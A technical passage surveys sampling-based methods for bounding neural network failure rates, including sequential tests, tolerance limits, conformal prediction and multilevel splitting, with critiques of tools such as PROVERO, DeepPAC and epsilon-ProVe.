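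SMC researchers often call this rule the Okamoto bound, after the statistician who proved it for pass-or-fail samples in 1959. It holds for any value of q, but that generality requires more samples. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates that an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples under the Okamoto bound, but at most 9,701 with the Clopper-Pearson interval, described below. The paper advises against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities. The bound is especially inefficient for rare failures, since an error of one in a million at 99% confidence would take 2.6 trillion samples.

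### Ruling out a failure rate

Usually the engineer doesn't need an accurate estimate of q and only wants to show that it is small. If the network fails at rate q, the chance that n samples all pass is (1 − q)^n. When this chance is at most δ, a clean run rules out q, and every higher rate, with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q}.$$

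At 99% confidence, ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more takes 459 samples with no failures, and ruling out a rate of one in a million or more takes about 4.6 million. A computer that evaluates 10,000 images a second needs under eight minutes for the larger number. One in a billion would take more than five days, so some methods steer the sampling towards rare failures. The zero-failure rule also gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality on the same samples. If all 26,492 samples from the Hoeffding calculation pass, the rule shows that q is at most about 1 in 5,750, rather than 1%.

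If some samples fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning. Its upper limit u is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule. One failure in 459 samples raises the 99% upper limit from 1% to 1.44%. For a two-sided interval, the analyst replaces δ with δ/2 in the upper limit and sets the lower limit to the rate at which k or more failures would have probability δ/2. Budde and colleagues recommend this interval because, unlike the textbook approximations, it keeps its stated confidence level for every value of q.

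A test that allows no failures can easily reject a good network. A network with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 37% chance of at least one failure in 459 samples. Taking more samples and allowing a few failures reduces this risk. Each plan in this table rules out a failure rate of 1% with 99% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Samples | Chance that a network failing at 0.1% passes |
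|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 63% |
| 1 | 662 | 86% |
| 2 | 838 | 95% |
| 3 | 1,001 | 98% |
| 4 | 1,157 | 99.3% |

### Why the plan has to come first

The analyst must choose a row of this table before sampling. Suppose the plan was 459 samples with no failures, but one sample fails and the analyst extends the run to 662 because the next row allows one failure. A network with a 1% failure rate now has two chances to pass. It passes at 459 samples with probability 0.99% and at 662 with a further 0.60%, so the chance of wrongly passing it is about 1.6%, which exceeds the permitted 1%.

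Checking after every sample is worse. If the analyst recomputes the 99% upper limit each time and stops as soon as it is below 1%, with no cap on the number of samples, a network whose failure rate is exactly 1% is certain to pass eventually because of random variation in k/n. Stopping a fixed plan early is harmless if the remaining samples cannot change the verdict, for instance after the fifth failure in a plan that allows four.

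The same mistake is common in software. Of ten SMC tools that let users specify the precision of an estimate, Budde and colleagues found that only two use a sound method by default. Six of the others recompute an interval after every sample and stop once it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the same samples as the estimate, so the tool tends to stop when the estimate is misleading. A sound alternative is to allocate part of δ to a rough first estimate, use it to calculate how many more samples are needed, and then take exactly that many.

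### Wald's sequential test

Some tests allow a check after every sample from the start. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced it, and Younes and Simmons later brought it into model checking. The test decides between two failure rates, for example a good rate of 0.1% and a bad rate of 1%, with an allowed error probability of 1% in each direction.

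After each sample, the analyst divides the probability of the result at the bad rate by its probability at the good rate. This ratio is 0.01/0.001, or 10, for a failure and 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, for a pass. The analyst multiplies the ratios as the samples come in and chooses the bad rate if the product reaches 99, or the good rate if it falls to 1/99.

The number 99 is 0.99/0.01, where 0.99 is one minus one error probability and 0.01 is the other. Every sequence of results that ends with a decision for the bad rate is at least 99 times as likely at the bad rate as at the good one. These sequences have a total probability of at most 1 at the bad rate, so the probability of wrongly deciding for the bad rate at the good rate is at most 1/99, or about 1.01%. The same argument limits the opposite error.

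Taking logarithms makes the test easier to follow because it turns the product into a sum. Each pass subtracts 0.00905 from the sum, each failure adds 2.303, and the test stops when the sum reaches −4.595 or 4.595. Since 4.595/0.00905 is just under 508, the test accepts the good rate after 508 passes with no failures. Each failure cancels about 254 passes, so the test needs 763 passes if one sample fails along the way and 1,017 if two fail. The test decides for the bad rate if a third failure arrives before the 256th pass. Two failures are enough only if they fall within the first three samples.

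If the true rate is 0.1%, this test takes a little under 700 samples on average, compared with 1,157 for the fixed plan with the same error limits. The overview by Legay and colleagues swaps the test's two decisions, so code that follows it literally would accept bad networks and reject good ones. In an example from the overview, the permitted error rates are 20% and 10%. Wald's argument guarantees only that the real rates are at most 22.2% and 12.5%, but in 10,000 simulated runs they were about 17.5% and 8.2%. The real rates are lower because the product usually overshoots the limit at which the test stops.

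Failure rates between 0.1% and 1% form the indifference region, where the analyst accepts either answer. A network that fails at a rate of 0.4% has a roughly even chance of passing, and the test takes more than a thousand samples on average to decide. A narrower region lets the test distinguish between closer failure rates, but it requires more samples. To accept a rate of 0.1% over 0.2%, the test needs at least 4,589 passing samples.

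Because of the indifference region, a pass rules out a failure rate of 1% or more but does not show that the rate is 0.1% or lower. A network that fails at a rate of 0.3%, for example, will pass more often than not. The error probabilities apply to one test of one image, so the chance of at least one wrong result grows as an engineer tests more images.

### SOCRATES: the sequential test beside a search

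Pham, Li and Sun (2020) built *SOCRATES*, a platform that lets users run different kinds of analysis on the same network and property. It has five engines, including the verifier DeepPoly. The two new engines were Wald's sequential test and an optimiser that searches for counterexamples. The optimiser gives each input a score, which is zero if the input breaks the property and positive otherwise, and follows the gradient to reduce it.

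Pham and colleagues' worked example uses one of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks. The property forbids one particular output when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They set the threshold at 95%, with an indifference region from 94.5% to 95.5% and both error probabilities at 5%. The test accepted the property after 300 samples, and the optimiser then found a counterexample. Each step took less than a second.

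They conclude from the test that the network satisfies the property with probability at least 95.5%, but the test's error limit only rules out probabilities of 94.5% or less. Judging by the sample count, the sampler probably drew a counterexample itself, since with these settings a run without failures ends after 280 samples and a run with exactly one failure ends after 300. The test still accepted the property, as it should when it tolerates failures in about 5% of samples. An SMC tool should save every failing input it draws as a counterexample.

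Pham and colleagues ran both new engines, but none of the verifiers, on 2,494 tasks covering 73 networks. Most tasks test whether small changes to an image or text can alter the network's answer. Others test whether changing a person's age, race or gender can alter a prediction about them.

| Engine | Tasks passed | Tasks failed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 1,492 | 1,002 | 1 h 49 min |
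| Sequential test, 90% threshold | 2,368 | 126 | 41 min |
| Sequential test, 95% threshold | 2,341 | 153 | 42 min |
| Sequential test, 99% threshold | 2,280 | 214 | 44 min |

The optimiser passes a task when it finds no counterexample, even though one may exist. Even at the 99% threshold, at least 788 tasks passed the sequential test although the optimiser had found a counterexample. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, all 99 tasks passed the sequential test, although the optimiser found counterexamples for 89 of them. Both results can be correct if the failing images are rare.

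The optimiser also missed failures. On a network that predicts income from census data, it found counterexamples in 24 of 86 tasks, while the sequential test at the 99% threshold rejected the property in 41. The test can only reject a property after drawing at least one failing input, so random sampling found a counterexample in at least 17 tasks where the optimiser found none. This is probably because only three features could vary in these tasks, so random samples could cover the space well. Sampling is worth trying even when the aim is to find a counterexample, particularly if few features can vary.

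### PROVERO: easy questions first

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach to stopping early. Its tool, PROVERO, decides whether the violation probability is at most a threshold θ or more than θ + η, where η is the width of the indifference region. The probability of error must be at most δ.

Suppose θ is 10% and η is 0.1%. Telling 10% from 10.1% takes many samples, but less precision is enough if the true rate is 30%. PROVERO therefore begins with wide intervals. Above the threshold, it first tests whether the rate is below 10.1% or close to 100%, which takes few samples. If the result is inconclusive, it halves the interval and tests again with fresh samples. It does the same below the threshold. It tests 10% against 10.1% directly only if all the easier tests are inconclusive. To keep the total error below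 δ, PROVERO divides δ equally among all the tests it might run, about 19 in this example. For a true rate of 30%, Baluta and colleagues report that it reaches the right answer after 4,246 samples.

PROVERO was tested on 38 networks. Thirty-three classify handwritten digits and have between about 3,000 and 90,000 hidden units, and five are large photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million. PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases for the digit networks and more than 98% for the large ones. The verifier ERAN timed out on all five large networks, though verifiers have since made progress on one of them, VGG-16. Whenever ERAN proved that a digit network was robust, PROVERO also accepted it. That agreement is reassuring about the code but is little evidence for the method, since sampling cannot find failures where there are none.

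PROVERO needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on networks with built-in randomness, which ERAN cannot handle. One such network, PixelDP, adds noise to its calculations and computes how large a change each image can withstand. Using 20,753 samples per image, PROVERO still certified that fewer than 1% of changes at five times that size make the network misclassify the image.

In the reported experiments, PROVERO used 27 to 687 times fewer samples than a simpler method, depending on the network and settings. Part of this difference comes from the simpler method's loose formula, which requires 55 million samples when η is 0.001 and δ is 0.01. Hoeffding's rule with ε = η/2 would need 10.6 million, and PROVERO would use 5 to 130 times fewer samples than that.

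Wald's test would probably have needed even fewer samples than PROVERO. For a threshold of 0.1% and the same η, PROVERO took between about 640,000 and 750,000 samples per image on VGG-16, VGG-19 and Inception-v3. The equivalent Wald test, of 0.1% against 0.2%, can accept after 4,589 consecutive passes. By Wald's approximation, it needs about 30,000 samples on average at the failure rate that requires the most samples. Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO's sample counts only with those of the simpler method.

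Baluta and colleagues also tested whether sampling could substitute for an attack. For each image, they compared the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still certified a violation probability below about 0.1% with the smallest size at which an attack succeeded. Over 25 images per network, the average correlation was 0.86 for one standard attack and 0.84 for another, though it was as low as 0.39 for individual networks. Images that resist random noise thus tend to resist attacks too. They suggest using the certified size to compare the robustness of different networks, but this evidence doesn't directly support that use, because they calculated each correlation among images on a single network. The correlation could be high even for a network that is much easier to attack than its resistance to noise suggests.

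### One failing pixel

In the earlier example, there are 401,408 ways to change one pixel in the photograph of a red light to an extreme colour, and a computer can check them all in about 40 seconds. Suppose exactly one of these changes makes the network read the light as green. If the analyst samples the changes uniformly, q is 1/401,408, or about 2.5 in a million.

A run of 459 samples has a 0.11% chance of including the failing image. In the other 99.89% of runs, the analyst correctly reports, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. This report would still be true if 4,000 of the changes turned the light green. Wald's test of 0.1% against 1% would almost certainly accept the network after 508 passes. That decision would be correct, because the true failure rate is about 400 times lower than 0.1%.

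To find the failing image with 99% probability, the analyst needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1 - 1/401{,}408)} \approx 1.85 \text{ million}$$

samples, 4.6 times as many as there are images to check. The extra work comes from drawing some images repeatedly while missing others. The ratio is the same for any large perturbation set, so independent random sampling is always a more expensive way to find a lone counterexample than checking every case. If five of the changes failed, about 370,000 samples would be enough to find one of them with the same probability, slightly fewer than a full enumeration.

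## Bound the extreme outputs from samples

A pass-or-fail test discards most of the information in a sample. Perturbed images with margins of 2.7 and 0.1 both pass, though the second nearly fails. If the analyst keeps the values, the same samples can also show how high or low the outputs usually go.

### What the largest sample bounds

If we draw n inputs independently from the input distribution and run the network on each, the largest output falls below the 99th percentile of the output distribution only if all n outputs do. The probability of this is at most 0.99^n, which is just under 1% for n = 459. So with 99% confidence, the largest of 459 outputs is at or above the 99th percentile, and a new input from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of producing a larger output.

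A value with this property is called a tolerance limit. With confidence 1 − R^n, the largest of n sampled outputs is at least as large as a share R of all outputs, whatever their distribution. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a table of the required sample sizes, credits the general procedure to the statistician Wilks.

The zero-failure rule also needed 459 samples because it uses the same calculation, but the engineer had to fix a limit in advance. Here the limit comes from the samples. If the smallest of 459 margins is 0.7, the analyst can report with 99% confidence that at most 1% of margins are below 0.7. The pass-or-fail test would show only that at most 1% are zero or less.

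A two-sided range, from the smallest sample to the largest, takes more samples because outputs can escape at either end. The n samples cut the distribution into n + 1 slices of probability, one below the smallest sample, one above the largest and the rest between neighbours. If the outputs are continuous, so that ties don't occur, every pair of slices behaves like every other pair. The two outer slices together therefore hold more than 1% exactly as often as the top two slices do, which happens when at most one sample lands in the top 1% of outputs. The chance of this is

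$$0.99^n + n \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.99^{\,n-1},$$

and it first drops below 1% at n = 662, the same number as for the test plan that allowed one failure.

The largest sample can be far above the percentile it bounds. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) reports 360 trials, each with 5,000 samples from a known distribution. The largest sample exceeded the target percentile in every trial, and for a normal distribution it was always at least 0.78 standard deviations above the 99th percentile. An analyst who wants a closer limit can use a lower-ranked sample. With 1,157 samples, for example, the fifth largest is still a valid 99% limit at 99% confidence, because only four samples rank above it and the plan with 1,157 samples allowed four failures.

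### Why the true maximum stays open

A tolerance limit bounds a percentile of the outputs and leaves the true maximum completely open. Take a function that is 0 everywhere except on a region of probability 10⁻⁶, where it is 1. The chance that ten thousand samples all miss the region is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99.$$

In 99% of runs, then, all ten thousand sampled outputs are 0, and the analyst reports with 99% confidence that at least 99.95% of outputs are at or below 0. The report is correct, since the true share is 99.9999%. But the maximum output is 1, and the analyst would see the same samples if it were 1,000.

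Three ReLU neurons can form a narrow spike like this, so a real network could contain one. Fitting an extreme-value distribution to the sampled zeros would not reveal it, but a bound on the function's slope could limit its height.

The problem gets worse when the analyst wants the whole set of possible outputs. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out that an estimated set can satisfy a probability bound and still miss a thin region far from everything it contains. They found that the number of samples needed to come within a given distance of every state a dynamical system can reach grows exponentially with the number of state variables, even if the starting set has no thin parts and nearby states separate at a limited rate. For ten variables, an error of a tenth of the starting set's radius and 99% confidence, their formula gives a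 worst-case minimum of 19 million samples, and each further variable multiplies this by at least five.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, a technique from control engineering, extends tolerance limits to several outputs at once. For a network with two outputs, the analyst might find the smallest disc that contains all the sampled output pairs, then bound the probability that a new pair falls outside it.

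The same samples can be used to fit the smallest disc and to test it, because at most three of them determine the disc. Removing any of the others leaves it unchanged, so those others can serve as the test. A more flexible shape depends on more of the samples, which leaves fewer to test it.

Akella and colleagues state the general result. Suppose that the fit is a convex optimisation problem with d adjustable numbers, and let V be the probability that a new sample falls outside the fitted set. Then for N samples,

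$$P(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that fewer than d of the N samples land in a region of probability ε. Each adjustable number after the first therefore adds as many samples as allowing one more failure in a test plan. Covering 99% of outputs with 99% confidence takes 459 samples for an upper limit, 662 for an interval, and 838 for a disc, which has two coordinates for its centre and one number for its radius. Many papers use the simpler rule N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. The guarantee still holds under this rule, but it requires more samples than necessary, with 1,522 for the disc.

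A larger set around the outputs can sometimes certify safety when the smallest one can't. Anderson and Sojoudi show this with a two-neuron network in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*. The network's outputs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. Every output is safe, but the smallest disc around the triangle reaches down to −1, so it can't certify this. A larger disc, of radius 1.42 centred at (1, 1), also contains the triangle but reaches down only to −0.42, so it can. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore look for the set that stays furthest from the unsafe region, with an optional penalty on its size.

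For classifiers they use half-spaces instead of discs, and the bound from the best half-space is the smallest sampled margin. They took 25,026 samples per image to cover 99.9% of margins with 99.999% confidence. Wilks's formula would have given the same guarantee with 11,508 samples.

They tested four networks that classify digits, with two or three hidden layers of 20 or 1,024 neurons, on ten images each. With uniform noise of size 0.1 in every pixel, the smallest sampled margin averaged 10.25 and 12.57 on the two small networks. An exact solver had found that the smallest perturbation that makes these networks misclassify an image averages about 0.07. So a typical image has a counterexample within the noise range, even though at least 99.9% of its noisy versions keep a comfortable margin.

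On the largest of the four networks, at the same noise size, the average bound was 31.1. PROVEN, which calculates its bound from linear functions instead of samples, gave −729 and so certified nothing. A larger network for small colour photographs, with five layers of 2,048 neurons, showed the same pattern. The exact size of the gap between the two methods' bounds is doubtful. At noise of size 0.01 on the largest digit network, PROVEN's bound implies that 99.9% of margins exceed about 69, but the smallest of just 101 sampled margins averaged 37. Both can hardly be true of the same margins, but the target class was random, so the two methods may have measured margins against different classes.

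### DeepPAC: a linear model with an error band

Uniform noise rarely pushes every pixel in the harmful direction at once. If the margin depends equally on 784 pixels, the worst combination of changes lowers it by about 48 times its standard deviation under the noise. The smallest sampled margin is far above this worst case, but a model fitted to the samples can estimate the worst case.

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepPAC, a tool that fits such a model around one image. For each wrong class, DeepPAC approximates that class's score minus the correct class's score with a linear function of the pixels. It chooses the coefficients that minimize λ, the largest error on any sample. By the scenario theorem, the probability that the model's error on a new random input exceeds λ is at most a chosen value.

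The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs when pixels with positive coefficients are at their upper limits and pixels with negative coefficients are at their lower limits. DeepPAC adds λ to this maximum and certifies the image if the result is negative for every wrong class. For the two-neuron network that outputs the absolute value of x, the best line between −1 and 1 is flat at 0.5 and λ is 0.5, which gives the correct upper bound of 1.

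The simple rule requires too many samples when the model has many coefficients. For a digit image with 784 pixels and nine wrong classes, the model has over 7,000 coefficients, so the rule would require about 1.4 million samples for an error rate of 1% at 99.9% confidence. To reduce the number of samples, DeepPAC fits a rough model to one batch, freezes most of the coefficients, and adjusts only the most important ones on a fresh batch. With 8,000 fresh samples, it can adjust about 32 coefficients. It then uses a final batch to set λ for all the classes together.

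Li and colleagues evaluated DeepPAC on 20 networks. On twelve digit classifiers, they compared the largest perturbation size that each of several tools would accept. DeepPAC's estimate was mostly between the size that the verifier ERAN could prove safe and the size at which an attack succeeded. PROVERO usually accepted changes of more than 100 brightness levels out of 255, well beyond the size at which the attack succeeded. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that DeepPAC is more accurate. That is true for estimating worst-case robustness, but PROVERO only tests whether failures are rare, and they can be rare even at sizes where an attack succeeds.

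They also analysed two ResNet50 networks, which classify full-size photographs, using 121,600 samples per image and changes of up to 4 brightness levels. With ten classes, DeepPAC certified 30 of 50 images on one network and 29 on the other, in under half an hour each. The attack had found only one counterexample per network, so most of the uncertified images may also be robust. With 1,000 classes, DeepPAC certified only 10 and 6 images.

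A DeepPAC certificate is still not a worst-case bound. The error band holds for at least 99% of random inputs, but the input that maximizes the model is not a typical random input, so the true error there could be much larger than λ. That input is worth running through the network anyway. In a test of Baidu's commercial image recognition service, DeepPAC could not certify a photograph of a dandelion, and the input its model predicted to be worst made the service rank "sky" first.

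### ε-ProVe: what a "safe" region is

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses tolerance limits to locate a network's failures, which a single violation probability doesn't do. Its method, ε-ProVe, rewrites the property so that a negative output means a violation. It then samples 3,500 inputs from a box and records the smallest and largest outputs. If the smallest is at least zero, it labels the box safe, and if the largest is negative, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the procedure on each half, down to a minimum size.

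"Safe" here means that at most 0.5% of the box violates the property, so a safe box can contain counterexamples. Marzari and colleagues give 99.9% confidence that all the safe boxes meet this limit, provided there are no more than 10,000. Unlike a verifier's range, the sampled range is always inside the true one, so a sampled range above zero doesn't prove that the output stays above zero for inputs between the samples.

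Marzari and colleagues also calculate the confidence from the number of boxes the method returns, but it depends on how many the method tests, because each test is another chance for a bad box to pass. This probably matters little in their experiments, because 3,500 samples per box are enough for about 41,000 tests.

The table compares the share of the input space that ε-ProVe labelled safe with a reference value. The reference is an exact count for the two small networks and an estimate from a million random samples for the others.

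| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share labelled safe | Reference share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network A | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Small network B | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Robot navigation 2 | 22 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

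The exact counts took more than three hours each, so the time savings on the small networks are large. A formal verifier confirmed that the two networks with a score of 100% have no violations. Plain sampling estimated the safe share of ACAS Xu 2.1 in 0.6 seconds, much faster than ε-ProVe, but it didn't show where the safe inputs are.

The ACAS Xu 2.1 result also depends heavily on the definition of "safe". About 0.75% of the input space violates the property. The safe boxes cover 97.47% of the space, and up to 0.5% of each box may violate the property, so the guarantee would still hold if about two thirds of all the violations were inside them. Verifiers now settle many ACAS Xu problems in a second or two, so an engineer could run one on each of the 2,462 boxes and replace the statistical guarantee with a proof for most of the map.

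### Conformal prediction for millions of outputs

Conformal prediction gives a similar limit for the next sample alone. If all the samples are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them. After 99 samples, the chance that the next one is the largest so far is exactly 1 in 100, so the largest of the 99 is an upper limit with 99% coverage.

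Wilks's limit needed 459 samples for 99% coverage because its guarantee is stronger. The conformal guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets, the samples used to set the limit. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that the coverage changes with each new calibration set. With 99 samples, the limit covers at least 99% of outputs for only 63% of calibration sets. An engineer who calibrates once and then deploys the network needs a stated confidence level for that one calibration.

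*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki et al., 2025) gives such a confidence level for image segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. One of the paper's networks, BiSeNet, labels street scenes and produces 8.3 million scores per image. Setting a separate limit for each score would require a tiny error probability for each one. The basic method instead divides each score's distance from its average by a scale for that score, and keeps only the largest ratio from each sampled output. A limit on this ratio gives an interval for every score, and with the stated probability, all the scores fall within their intervals at once. The method certifies a pixel if the interval for its original class is entirely above the intervals for all other classes.

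The worst score determines the width of every interval, so the intervals can be too wide to certify much. To tighten them, Hashemi and colleagues generate a separate set of outputs and form their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. They then approximate each new output with a point inside the hull and calibrate only the remaining error, which is usually much smaller than the output. They add this error to the hull to get the final range.

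The analysis of BiSeNet used 8,000 calibration samples and set the limit at the second largest ratio, which covers 99.9% of perturbed images with 99.7% confidence. It took 18 minutes on average, compared with 10 minutes for a medical network with 5 million parameters and 6 minutes for one with 15 million. In a direct check on a small network with two outputs, about 12 of a million fresh outputs fell outside the range, below the allowed 100.

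Researchers were applying conformal prediction to dynamical systems by 2023. In *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026), a Transformer predicts a set of future outputs, and a calibration step enlarges the set just enough to reach the required coverage. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses the stronger guarantee, which applies to the particular calibration set the analyst drew.

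Hashemi and colleagues also compared their basic conformal method with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the image many times and takes the most common label for each pixel. On street scenes, the better of two smoothing methods left between 5% and 28% of pixels uncertified, while the conformal method left less than 0.1%. They acknowledge that the guarantees differ, because smoothing covers every image within a given distance of the original but applies only to the smoothed network. The conformal guarantee applies to the unsmoothed network and assumes that images are drawn uniformly from within that distance.

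Such uniform draws alter the image very little because they spread the change over all 6.3 million colour values. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, even the largest distance tested typically changes each one by less than a tenth of a brightness level. An attacker limited to the same distance could concentrate the whole change on a single pixel.

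## Estimate failures too rare for plain sampling

The precision of plain sampling depends on how many failures it finds, not on how many samples it takes. If the violation probability is q, then n samples contain about nq failures, give or take √(nq), so the relative error of the estimate is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{nq}}{nq} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}}.$$

An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If q is 10⁻⁸, collecting them takes 10¹⁰ runs, or about twelve days on a computer that evaluates 10,000 images a second. Some methods need fewer runs because they steer the samples towards failures and then correct the estimate for the steering. Others fit a curve to ordinary samples and extrapolate it, often without observing any failures.

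### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described it in 1951 for problems of particle transmission, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) mentions a later use on the driving policies of autonomous cars. The analyst picks a falling series of margins, L₀ = ∞ > L₁ > … > L_K = 0. An image can only have a margin of zero or less if its margin is also below every earlier threshold, so

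$$P\big(m(X) \le 0\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(m(X) \le L_k \mid m(X) \le L_{k-1}\big).$$

For noisy versions of the red-light photograph, a run might go like this:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy images from the input distribution and sort them by margin.
2. Set the first threshold so that the lowest tenth of the images are at or below it. Suppose this threshold is 2.1.
3. Discard the other 9,000 images and refill the set by copying survivors at random.
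4. Move every copy by a random walk. Each step proposes a small random change, and the walk accepts it only if the new image is in the perturbation set and its margin is still 2.1 or less.
5. Sort the new images, set the next threshold at their lowest tenth, say 1.6, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

Without the walk, the set would contain only copies of the survivors. If the input distribution is uniform and the walk is as likely to propose a move from image A to image B as the reverse, images spread evenly over the region below the threshold stay evenly spread. For other distributions, the walk also rejects some moves to less likely images.

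If the threshold reaches zero at the tenth level and every level keeps a tenth of the images, the estimate is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. The last factor is usually a little larger; for example, it is 0.3 if 3,000 of the final 10,000 images fail. If the samples were independent, each factor would have a relative error of 3%, and the ten errors would combine to about 9.5%. Nine rounds of 1,000 walk steps for each of 10,000 images take 90 million evaluations, or two and a half hours at 10,000 a second. Plain sampling would need about a trillion evaluations for the same precision, or more than three years at that speed.

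The run also produces failing images, so a non-zero estimate always comes with counterexamples, even if the estimate is wrong.

### How splitting compares with plain sampling

Webb and colleagues used splitting to estimate the violation probability. They first tried it on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The benchmark has 500 properties, and formal verification had already shown that 172 can be violated and the other 328 always hold. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172. Plain sampling missed eight of them despite drawing 10¹⁰ samples per property, so each of those eight is probably violated less than once in two billion draws. Both methods estimated a probability of zero for all 328 properties that hold. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

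The two methods agreed closely where plain sampling found enough failures for a reliable estimate, down to violation probabilities of about three in ten million. For rarer violations, the counterexamples are real, but no independent check confirms the estimated probabilities.

Larger networks needed longer walks for the splitting estimates to agree with plain sampling. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. A similar network for CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many inputs, needed more steps. The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, and memory limited it to processing 300 images at a time. Its splitting estimates also matched plain sampling, but five million plain samples were too few to check probabilities far below one in a million.

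If no violation exists, the thresholds gradually approach the lowest margin and never reach zero, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore preset a minimum probability at which it stops and returns zero. In one experiment on digits the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 levels to reach if each has probability 0.1. Even with so low a minimum, a returned zero does not prove that no image fails. If each of a digit image's 784 pixels can take 51 brightness levels, the image has about 10¹³³⁹ versions, and a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ would still be about 10¹²³⁰ failing images.

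A robust image always gets an estimate of zero, so the share of images with a zero estimate is an upper limit on the share that are robust. The share that a verifier certifies is a lower limit, since the verifier may fail to certify some robust images. Webb and colleagues applied both methods to a network during training and found that the verifier ran out of memory at the larger perturbation sizes, while splitting did not.

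### A confidence level from two images

Webb and colleagues gave no confidence level for a result of zero. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) derives one for Last Particle, a variant of splitting that replaces one image at a time. It keeps N images, discards the one with the highest margin, and replaces it with a copy of one of the others. A random walk then moves the copy while keeping its margin below that of the discarded image.

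The confidence comes from how each step changes the probability that a fresh draw has a lower margin than the image just discarded. This probability starts near 1 and shrinks with every step. If each replacement is an independent draw from the region below the threshold, the natural logarithm of the probability falls by 1/N per step on average, and the random variation around that average follows the same distribution for every network.

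With N = 2, a fall from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, or 23 in the natural logarithm, takes 46 steps on average, and 64 steps are enough in 99% of runs. So if the violation probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or more, at least 99% of runs reach a failing image within 64 steps. If a run completes 64 steps without a failure, the analyst can rule out a violation probability of 10⁻¹⁰ or more with 99% confidence.

With 40 walk steps per replacement, this takes about 2,600 evaluations, while the zero-failure rule would need 46 billion samples to support the same claim. Lowering the limit to 10⁻³⁰ increases the number of replacements only from 64 to 167. If no failing input exists, the test always accepts the network, and whenever it rejects a network, it provides a counterexample.

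The main weakness is the assumption that replacements are independent. Tit and colleagues prove that the real procedure approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the walk gets longer, but their proof does not establish whether 40 steps are enough for a particular network. The assumption is especially doubtful with two images, because every replacement starts as a copy of the only survivor.

Their test on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks suggests this matters in practice. With N = 2 and a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, Last Particle accepted all 107 cases that the verifier ERAN had proved, but also nine in which ERAN had found a violation. The results were the same in all ten repetitions.

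Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a limit that was not low enough, but this seems unlikely. If each of the five inputs can take about 10⁷ values, roughly the resolution of single-precision numbers, there are about 10³⁵ possible combinations, so even a single failing combination would have a probability near 10⁻³⁵. It is more likely that the walk never reached the failing combinations, or that some of ERAN's results were wrong. If the walk missed them, the stated confidence level did not hold for those networks.

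The method scales well. On photographs with uniform noise of size 0.02, it accepted 81 of 100 images for ResNet50 and 71 for MobileNet at a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, using about 1,400 to 1,500 evaluations per image. But there were no verifier results for these networks to expose any similar errors.

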